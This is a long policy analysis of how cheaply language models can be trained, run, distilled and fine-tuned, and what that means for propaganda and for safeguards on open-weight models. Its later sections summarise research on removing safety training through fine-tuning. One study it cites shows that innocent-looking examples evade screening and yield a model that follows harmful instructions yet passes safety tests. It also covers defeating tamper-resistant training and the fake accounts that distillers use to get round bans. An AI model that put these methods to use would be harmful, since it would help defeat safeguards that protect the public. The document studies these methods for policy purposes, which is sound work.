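Meta reported 1.3 million GPU-hours for this model, which would cost $2.6 million at the same price. Meta's chips averaged only about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Chips sit idle while data moves between them or engineers fix faults, and Meta's total may cover more than one clean run. An inexperienced team would probably do no better than Meta, so $1 million is a low estimate.

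GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI trained it on only about 300 billion tokens. This took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations, less than half as many as training the much smaller Llama. Developers now train small models on far more text than they once did. This makes training more expensive, but the developer pays for it only once, while every user, including those with little money, benefits from a model that is small enough to run cheaply.

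Fine-tuning costs almost nothing by comparison. Training the same Llama on another 10 million tokens, or about 200,000 short posts, takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations by the same rule. One GPU can do that in 20 minutes for about 70 cents. The job also fits in one GPU's memory. Solaiman and colleagues report that full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 8 bytes per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 64 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80. Lighter methods, which adjust only a small part of the model, need much less. Collecting and cleaning the examples probably costs more than the computing.

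### What an individual can train

A hobbyist can now afford to train a model comparable to GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's AI chips at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy spent three hours and about $73 on eight H100s to train a model that scored slightly higher on a combination of 22 tests, according to a comparison quoted by Willison (2026). By 5 February, Karpathy had cut the time to 2 hours and 46 minutes, according to the leaderboard of nanochat, the project behind these runs. The price falls to about $20 on spare cloud capacity, which the provider can take back at any moment, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify.

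About a thousand dollars is enough to train a model noticeably better than GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an evening project finished on eight rented GPUs. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 43 hours on 65 billion tokens. It scored 0.384 on the CORE tests, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2.

The rule works well at this scale. One of the nanochat models in Vergnes's comparison has about 561 million parameters and was trained on 11.2 billion tokens. The rule gives an estimate of about 3.3 hours on eight GPUs, and the actual run took about 3 hours.

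Neither model would be much use to a propagandist, though. GPT-2 needed close human supervision to produce a steady supply of convincing messages, and Vergnes's model took nearly 500 times less computing to train than Llama 3 8B. Anyone able to train a model like this would also know how to download a better one for free.

### What the leading developers spend

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal data on model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the assumptions used above, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million GPU-hours, or nearly four months on 25,000 GPUs,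 and cost $140 million.

Anthropic added that in many cases it had used "considerably less" computing, so many of these models cost less to train. backslashN (2026) quotes this remark in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion, and notes that the total includes training after the main run. But the word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying there, thinks that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

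| Training run | Operations | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| A nanochat model at GPT-2's level, 2026 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | About $73 |
| Vergnes's model, 2026 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | $998 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ | At least $4.6 million |
| Llama 3 8B, 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | $1 million by the rule, $2.6 million from Meta's GPU-hours |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under about $140 million |

These costs leave out salaries, failed experiments and data preparation. A newcomer who spent $140 million also might not get a model as good as Claude, since Kaplan credits much of Claude's efficiency to better algorithms, which competitors don't necessarily know. Training a leading model therefore still costs too much for anyone except large companies and governments.

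Some recent progress didn't require better pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text. After pretraining, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic did not run all the tests in the same way, so the exact differences mean little. Still, the scores suggest that people who download a model can improve it without repeating the pretraining.

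### How fast the price falls

The cost of matching a given model falls every year, because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, and placed all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed this relationship:

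capability = k × log(training operations) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computing and b is the quality of the training method. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same method and data at several sizes, so capability differed mainly because of the amount of computing. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the computing, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

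The estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best training methods at each date rather than the most capable ones, they got about ninefold.

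GPT-2's cost fell more slowly, by 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, even including the benefit of better chips, which Ho and colleagues leave out. Methods may improve faster for large models than for small ones, a possibility that Ho and colleagues raise but did not have the data to test.

At a sixfold yearly gain, the cost of matching Llama 3 8B would fall to $1,000 in early 2028, about four years after the model's release in April 2024. At a 2.5-fold gain, it would take until late 2031. Training costs would have kept amateurs from having a model of this quality for most of the decade, but companies removed that barrier by publishing weights.

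### Running a downloaded model

A computer has to hold a model's parameters in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can round it to 4 bits with some loss of quality. Two parameters then fit in one byte, so 8 billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes and a trillion take up 500 gigabytes.

Solaiman and colleagues add about 20% for the memory a model uses while running. Very long texts need more. Llama 3.1 405B needs another 123 gigabytes to handle 128,000 tokens at once, its maximum. The table uses Solaiman and colleagues' early 2025 price of $32,000 for an H200, a chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. The parameter count for Amazon's Ergo comes from Raschka's gallery of models.

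| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | With 20% added | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | 16 GB | A good laptop |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 GB | 243 GB | 2 chips, $64,000 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 660 GB | 5 chips, $160,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 1,800 GB | 13 chips, $416,000 |

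The chips also need servers and electricity, and somebody has to set them up. The prices support Tse and colleagues' view that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced actors, at least if those actors want to own the hardware. But a laptop can now run models much larger than the 8-billion-parameter one that CopyCop used. By November 2026, Willison had written about running the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 on a laptop.

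A laptop runs a language model slowly, but fast enough to write propaganda. To generate each token, the computer has to read from memory all the weights the model uses. If a laptop reads 100 gigabytes a second, a 4-gigabyte model can produce at most 25 tokens a second. Even at half that rate, it would write about a million tokens a day, or roughly 18,000 posts of 40 words each. A day's electricity would cost less than a dollar. One person could not plausibly find an audience for that many posts, or enough accounts to publish them from.

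People can run a model too large for their computer's memory by reading the weights from a drive as they are needed. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, or about 28 gigabytes at 4 bits. A fast consumer drive might read that in five or six seconds, so a 200-word post would take nearly half an hour. That is too slow for conversation, but a lone operator could produce about fifty posts a day with a much stronger model than one that fits in memory.

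### Renting

Almost no one has to accept such delays, because renting is cheap. A customer can rent machines and install a model on them, or pay a host by the token to use a model that is already running.

Renting eight H100s costs $24 an hour at the nanochat documentation's price of $3 per GPU-hour. Their combined 640 gigabytes of memory is enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each. The cloud company knows who is paying and can switch the machines off, but it doesn't normally read customers' prompts to models on rented machines, so a small group with some technical skill gets most of the privacy of owning the hardware. Solaiman and colleagues note that cloud companies often give new customers free credits, which malicious users can exploit.

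Paying by the token takes the least money and skill. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Amazon charges $1 and $3 respectively for Ergo.

The French agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites published at least 8,913 articles. If each article took 1,500 tokens of instructions and source material and 1,500 tokens of output (about 1,000 words), generating them all would have cost about $320 with Claude Opus 5.5, $160 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $53 with Ergo.

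Models that reason before they answer use extra tokens, which customers also pay for. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens on one set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But even if reasoning quadrupled the output, using Kimi for the 8,913 articles would still cost less than $600.

These sums are trivial for an advertising agency, and a determined individual could afford most of them. So price is a poor guide to which model propagandists will use. They probably care more whether the host monitors their use. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model, and some may check their customers less carefully than the developer would.

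### How long withholding protects

Withholding a model protects the public only until a competitor publishes an equally good one. In December 2026, Raschka measured this period for each major open-weight model, counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

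Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1's score, came out only 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September. If Anthropic had published Fable 5.1's weights on the first day, people could have downloaded a model of that standard about two months earlier than they did.

The protection can last longer. Ergo matched the score of Claude Fable 5, which dates from 9 June, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed that score on 4 November. People therefore waited at most 148 days for an open-weight model that scored as well as Fable 5.

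The gap also grows in the time between open releases. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. It describes the average capability gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These measures may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without improving the model as much at other tasks. If the secret tests are the better guide, withholding a model delays access to an open equivalent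 by most of a year.

Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would add to any head start for defenders. Some of the open-weight models in these comparisons also need hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware. A person who wants to use a laptop, without a hosting company monitoring them, has to wait longer, until somebody publishes a small model that is just as good.

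If every developer kept its weights private, outsiders would have to train a substitute themselves, and the wait would be far longer. For Llama 3 8B, it would have meant a delay of years. A single company's decision to withhold its weights has a much smaller effect. Some competitors also distill closed models, so even a closed model may shorten the wait for its open-weight rivals.

### Tasks that need no new model

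The open-closed lag measures how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, but a propagandist needs only a model that is good enough. A small open-weight model that can rewrite a news story or produce fifty believable posts still works just as well after a better closed model comes out. Withholding the newest weights can keep people from abilities that appeared in the last few months, but not from those that have been in circulation for years.

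Most of the text in the documented influence operations falls into the older group. GPT-3 could already write much of it, and Llama 3 8B was good enough for CopyCop's hundreds of websites. In tests by Quelle and colleagues, Mistral's small Ministral 3B model complied with roughly nine in ten of the propaganda requests. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

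Whether a substitute model is good enough depends on the task. CopyCop's model left stray comments in published articles, which a careful operator would have had to remove by hand. Small models are also likely to be weaker in languages with little text online, and an operator who doesn't speak the language can't correct the mistakes. Long private conversations with many people are even harder, because the model has to stay in character and remember what each person said. For these uses, a few months without the best model could make an operation noticeably less effective.

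The lag matters most for long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision, on which Ergo trailed far behind Claude Fable 5.2. Finding and exploiting software flaws can be such a task, but the lag in hacking ability is measured separately. The lag doesn't matter to an amateur who wants a week's supply of political posts, because current open-weight models can already write them.

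## How fine-tuning spreads capability

Open-weight models catch up with closed ones partly by learning from them. A developer can keep its model's weights on its own servers, but customers can save the model's answers and use them to fine-tune another model, which is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones, but distilling another company's model is disputed.

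### How answers become training data

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in February 2026 by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains that the word once had a narrower meaning. In the original technique, from 2015, a "student" model learned to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gave to the possible next words. Companies that sell access don't reveal enough of those probabilities, so outsiders train on the text alone:

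1. The distiller collects prompts that cover the skills the student should learn.
2. Software sends the prompts to the teacher, usually through an API, and saves the replies. Replies that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are worth the most.
3. The distiller throws out refusals and wrong answers. Software can check code and arithmetic, and another model can grade the rest.
4. The distiller fine-tunes the student on the prompts and replies that remain.
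5. The student may then practise on its own, with rewards for good answers.

The fourth step works like pretraining, except that the text to predict is the teacher's. For each reply, the training software calculates

loss = −[log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …]

where p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the first token of the teacher's reply, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If the student gave a token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.1. The software adjusts the student's weights to make the loss smaller, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

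Training a student model on a teacher model's answers doesn't require the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different size and design. A provider can charge for the answers, limit them or hide the reasoning behind them, but selling access to a useful model still gives customers material for training another one.

### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

In March 2023, within weeks of the LLaMA leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* (2023) how cheap this could be. They started with 175 tasks written by people and used text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model descended from GPT-3, to produce 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on these examples took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared answers from the resulting model, also called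 Alpaca, with answers from text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing ones, and Stanford offered Alpaca only for noncommercial research. Stanford took down the public demo after about a week because of hosting costs and weak content filters, but the 52,000 examples and the training code stayed online.

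In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a leading model could be copied for $600, as a score of 90 to 89 had suggested. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on automatic tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowd workers often missed their factual errors. Adding more imitation data hardly improved the imitators, but starting from a larger model did.

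However, when Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model only on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question, it became much better at that kind of question. Imitation could therefore transfer a narrow skill, but copying everything ChatGPT could do would have taken an enormous and varied set of examples.

This finding reassured people who feared that anyone could clone a closed model, but it is less reassuring about propaganda. Someone writing fake comments needs a fluent style more than correct facts, and the cheap imitation models did acquire that style.

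Distillers now also train models on the teacher's reasoning, which can improve them more than final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 0.76% before training and 3.43% after training on questions and final answers. After training on worked solutions from a Gemini, Claude or GPT model, it scored between 52% and 55%. The gain was smaller on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where the model scored 11% after training on questions and final answers and between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions.

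Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same small model scores above 70% on GSM8K, so much of the jump on that test probably came from training that brought out an ability the model already had. The small gain on MATH fits Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion that the student model's own strength limits its gains.

### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April. By September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to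 July alone. The increase may reflect much heavier use of Claude that summer, or accounts that Anthropic had previously missed.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's written-out reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies |
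| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with some customers who used outside coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Some other methods needed fewer accounts or none. Resellers who give people in China access to Claude often save the conversations and sell them, and SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from such vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. So a company that Anthropic has banned can still buy Claude's answers from others, and Anthropic can't take back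 answers it has already sent.

Bans did little to interrupt the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated requests to make the pattern harder to spot. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes saved transcripts less useful for training. The experiment in *The Distillation Game* suggests that this helps only partly, since student models trained on summaries still improved, though less than those trained on the full reasoning.

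The claim in Anthropic's report that matters most for misuse is that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled from it. Filters, monitoring and account bans do not transfer because they are part of Anthropic's service, not of Claude's answers. A student model could, however, learn to refuse by training on refusals, and Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic after learning from ChatGPT. But a distiller who wants a capable model has little reason to keep the refusals, and usually discards them as failed answers.

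The propaganda tests by Quelle and colleagues fit this, since DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models complied far more often than Claude did. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied much less often than those models, so a company accused of distillation can still produce a fairly cautious model. Each developer does its own safety training, which probably affected the results more than anything the models learned from Claude.

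Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model became more useful for dangerous work in biology and hacking even when the saved exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. General reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Outsiders haven't confirmed the finding, but if it holds, a provider can't keep dangerous skills from being copied just by blocking questions about them.

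Blocking still had some effect on Zhipu, which gave up on Claude Fable and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu's researchers had built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws. After the switch, they took most of the solutions from another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Fable's safeguards kept Zhipu from using Fable for this work, but Zhipu could still get solutions elsewhere. Goldstein and colleagues described the same collective action problem for propaganda.

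### The companies' replies

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its account. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not respond in June to questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They instead quote Tian Feng, who said that distillation is widely used and that the accusation was an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

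Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied in July that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had "trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who called the accusation reckless and noted that a model's output is not copyrighted.

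Xian left out the three days in June when Fable was available before Anthropic switched it off. The timing is still a good answer to Kratsios, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's September report that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, the vast majority to Opus models rather than Fable. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot at the end of September.

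In September, several American agencies issued an advisory about Chinese distillation. It named six Chinese firms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and defended distillation, saying that developers around the world, including American ones, learn from one another's models this way. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

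Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with these companies and wants the American government to act against distillation. Its counts come from its own logs, and no outsider has published an audit of them. The counts also measure only how many answers the companies received, not how much those answers improved their models.

### How much distillation explains

Lambert tried to estimate the value of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. DeepSeek's share, about 150,000, was too small to matter. Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax had 13 million. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies together collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Olmo 3's comparable fine-tuning set had only 20 billion tokens.

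On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. Even if Alibaba could use only 1% of them, it would have about as many tokens as Olmo 3's whole set.

Lambert nevertheless doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese models' abilities. Outputs from a stronger teacher sometimes make a student worse, and finding out which ones help takes research. Lambert later argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation was becoming less important. A teacher's saved answers are most useful for getting a model started in a new field. After that, much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from attempts it generates itself, and a teacher's transcripts can't replace those. Lambert also thought it unlikely, given the dates, that Fable 5 had contributed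 to Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) presents distillation as somewhat more effective. It weakly suggests that distillation can reduce the computing a company needs to reach a given level of ability several-fold, though not tenfold, and by more for a narrow skill. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

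| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

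The 7-billion-parameter student runs on an ordinary laptop and solves nearly as many MATH problems as the teacher, but it does much worse on AIME and GPQA. A low-resource actor can therefore get a small model with one or two of the teacher's skills, but not one that does everything the teacher does. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

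Others doubt that Chinese developers depend on American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the effect oversold and says losing access would not slow the Chinese laboratories much. Interconnected, a different newsletter from Lambert's, predicts a temporary setback for some of them, chiefly independent ones without a large parent company's data. The White House said in April that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

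Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. If distillation cuts it threefold, that saving equals roughly seven months of such progress. Ending distillation might therefore lengthen the lag between open and closed models by some months. That would be a large increase on a lag of three or four months, but it wouldn't stretch the lag to years. Both the sixfold and threefold figures are very uncertain, and the effect would probably be smaller if Lambert is right.

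People with few resources rarely need to distill models themselves, because they benefit when a large company does it and publishes the weights. Later developers can also use those open-weight models as teachers, which Lambert thinks may be easier to learn from than the strongest closed ones. Even if a provider blocked every fake account, it could not stop people from using weights that are already public.

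### What adaptation adds for a propagandist

Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it again for their own purpose. The computing for a small run costs about a dollar, so the main question is whether the fine-tuned model is any better for propaganda than an ordinary model with good instructions.

Fine-tuning could improve small models in languages they write badly. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of open weights, because commercial developers may neglect those languages. The same training would help an operator who wants fake posts in one of them. Good training examples may be scarce, but a stronger hosted model can write them, and a request for several thousand ordinary Bengali or Swahili paragraphs would give the provider no reason for suspicion.

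Style is a weaker reason to fine-tune, because current models can follow a style from examples in the prompt, as Claude did with an activist's Telegram posts in the People's Mojahedin operation. Fine-tuning still helps, because the operator doesn't have to send the examples with every request, and a small model can keep up the style on a laptop, where no provider sees it. Fine-tuning can also change a model's slant, which CopyCop's operator wanted to do using Russian state news articles.

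The most worrying possibility is that fine-tuning makes a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in Science. They ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with a model instructed to change their minds. The typical conversation lasted about nine minutes and seven turns. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

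In two of the experiments, talking with a model moved opinions 41% and 52% more than reading a 200-word argument by the same model. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues then measured what made some conversations more persuasive than others.

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 27% more than a basic instruction to persuade |
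| Persuasion training, open-weight models | About 2.3 points more on average |
| Persuasion training, leading closed models | Less than 1 point more on average |
| Ten times more computing in the model's original training | About 1.6 points more |
| Adapting the argument to the individual participant | About 0.4 points more |

The persuasion training took two forms. Fine-tuning a model on earlier conversations that had gone well made no clear difference. Adding a second model to score possible replies did increase persuasion. The researchers trained this second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion. The conversational model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

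With this help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that runs on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then a leading closed model. This is strong evidence that political persuasion doesn't require the best available model. Across the experiments, training after the main run raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing.

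But the small model relied on a scoring model that was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so half of the system was closed. The researchers also needed tens of thousands of conversations with people who reported their opinions before and after, which a troll farm with a survey budget could collect but a person with a laptop could not. An amateur could get most of the benefit only if somebody else published a scoring model that runs at home. By contrast, the instruction to use facts and evidence is free and works on both hosted and downloaded models.

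Hackenburg and colleagues had the models' 466,769 factual claims checked and found that 81% were more accurate than not. The methods that made a model more persuasive generally made it less accurate, apparently because it produced far more claims in the same time. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, opinions shifted by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. That inaccuracy is a serious drawback for an honest campaign but would matter little to a propagandist.

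These effects are large for political persuasion, but the participants were paid to have the conversation. Few people would spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a stranger's account, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit the effect outside a survey.

### Filtering the training data

Anyone with moderate skill can cheaply remove the safety training from a model whose weights they hold. Developers who want to publish weights safely therefore have to make the model less capable of harm or harder to retrain.

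O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the first approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which documents related to biological threats had been removed. To find these documents, they used a list of key terms to flag suspicious ones, then checked those with a classifier. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered text had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did about as well as the others on everything else.

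The filtered models also resisted learning about biological threats when the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining had failed more than ten times sooner, probably because safety training teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

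This protection has a large gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, for instance if the user pastes it in or connects the model to a search engine. Filtering therefore works best against amateurs who wouldn't know what to look up. The models were also small, and a stronger one might work out some of the missing material by itself.

Hacking is harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. The rest presumably came from better coding and reasoning, which Moonshot's customers want.

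Bengio and colleagues noted this conflict in November 2025, and added that developers can't easily be sure they have caught every harmful document in such large collections. Filtering is still useful in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised, but there is almost nothing to filter out for propaganda.

### Tamper-resistant training

The second approach is to train a model so that later fine-tuning does not restore capabilities the developer removed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the model's weights to make the attack less effective. The researchers reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

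Soon afterwards, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat this protection, even a different random order of the training examples. A safeguard that stops one version of an attack does little against an attacker who has the model file and can keep trying in private. Bengio and colleagues report a similar problem with "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model but has been reversed by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, and describe safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall.

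Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data made models less safe. A tamper-resistant model would have to withstand both harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attacks while remaining easy to adapt for legitimate work, which is one of the main reasons people download weights.

### Screening hosted fine-tuning

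Developers that offer fine-tuning on their own servers can also screen the customer's examples before training. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen training examples with its moderation software and a system based on GPT-4.

Within months of OpenAI opening GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a handful of harmful examples could greatly weaken the model's refusals for less than a dollar. Harmless examples weakened them too, though less. Better screening should catch openly harmful examples, but Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that checking examples one at a time isn't enough. Each of their examples looked innocent, yet the GPT-4 model they trained acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. It also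 passed the safety tests they ran.

A provider can still detect and stop misuse in ways that the publisher of a downloadable model can't. It can test the altered model, keep filtering what customers send and receive, restrict fine-tuning to customers it has checked, and cut off access to a model months later. Halawi and colleagues' method took real expertise, so these controls probably stop most amateurs who want help with something plainly dangerous.

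They would do much less against a propagandist, whose training examples can look just like a public relations firm's. The examples would seldom show that the posts were to appear under false names, though the provider might learn this from the customer's other requests.

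## Detecting machine-written text

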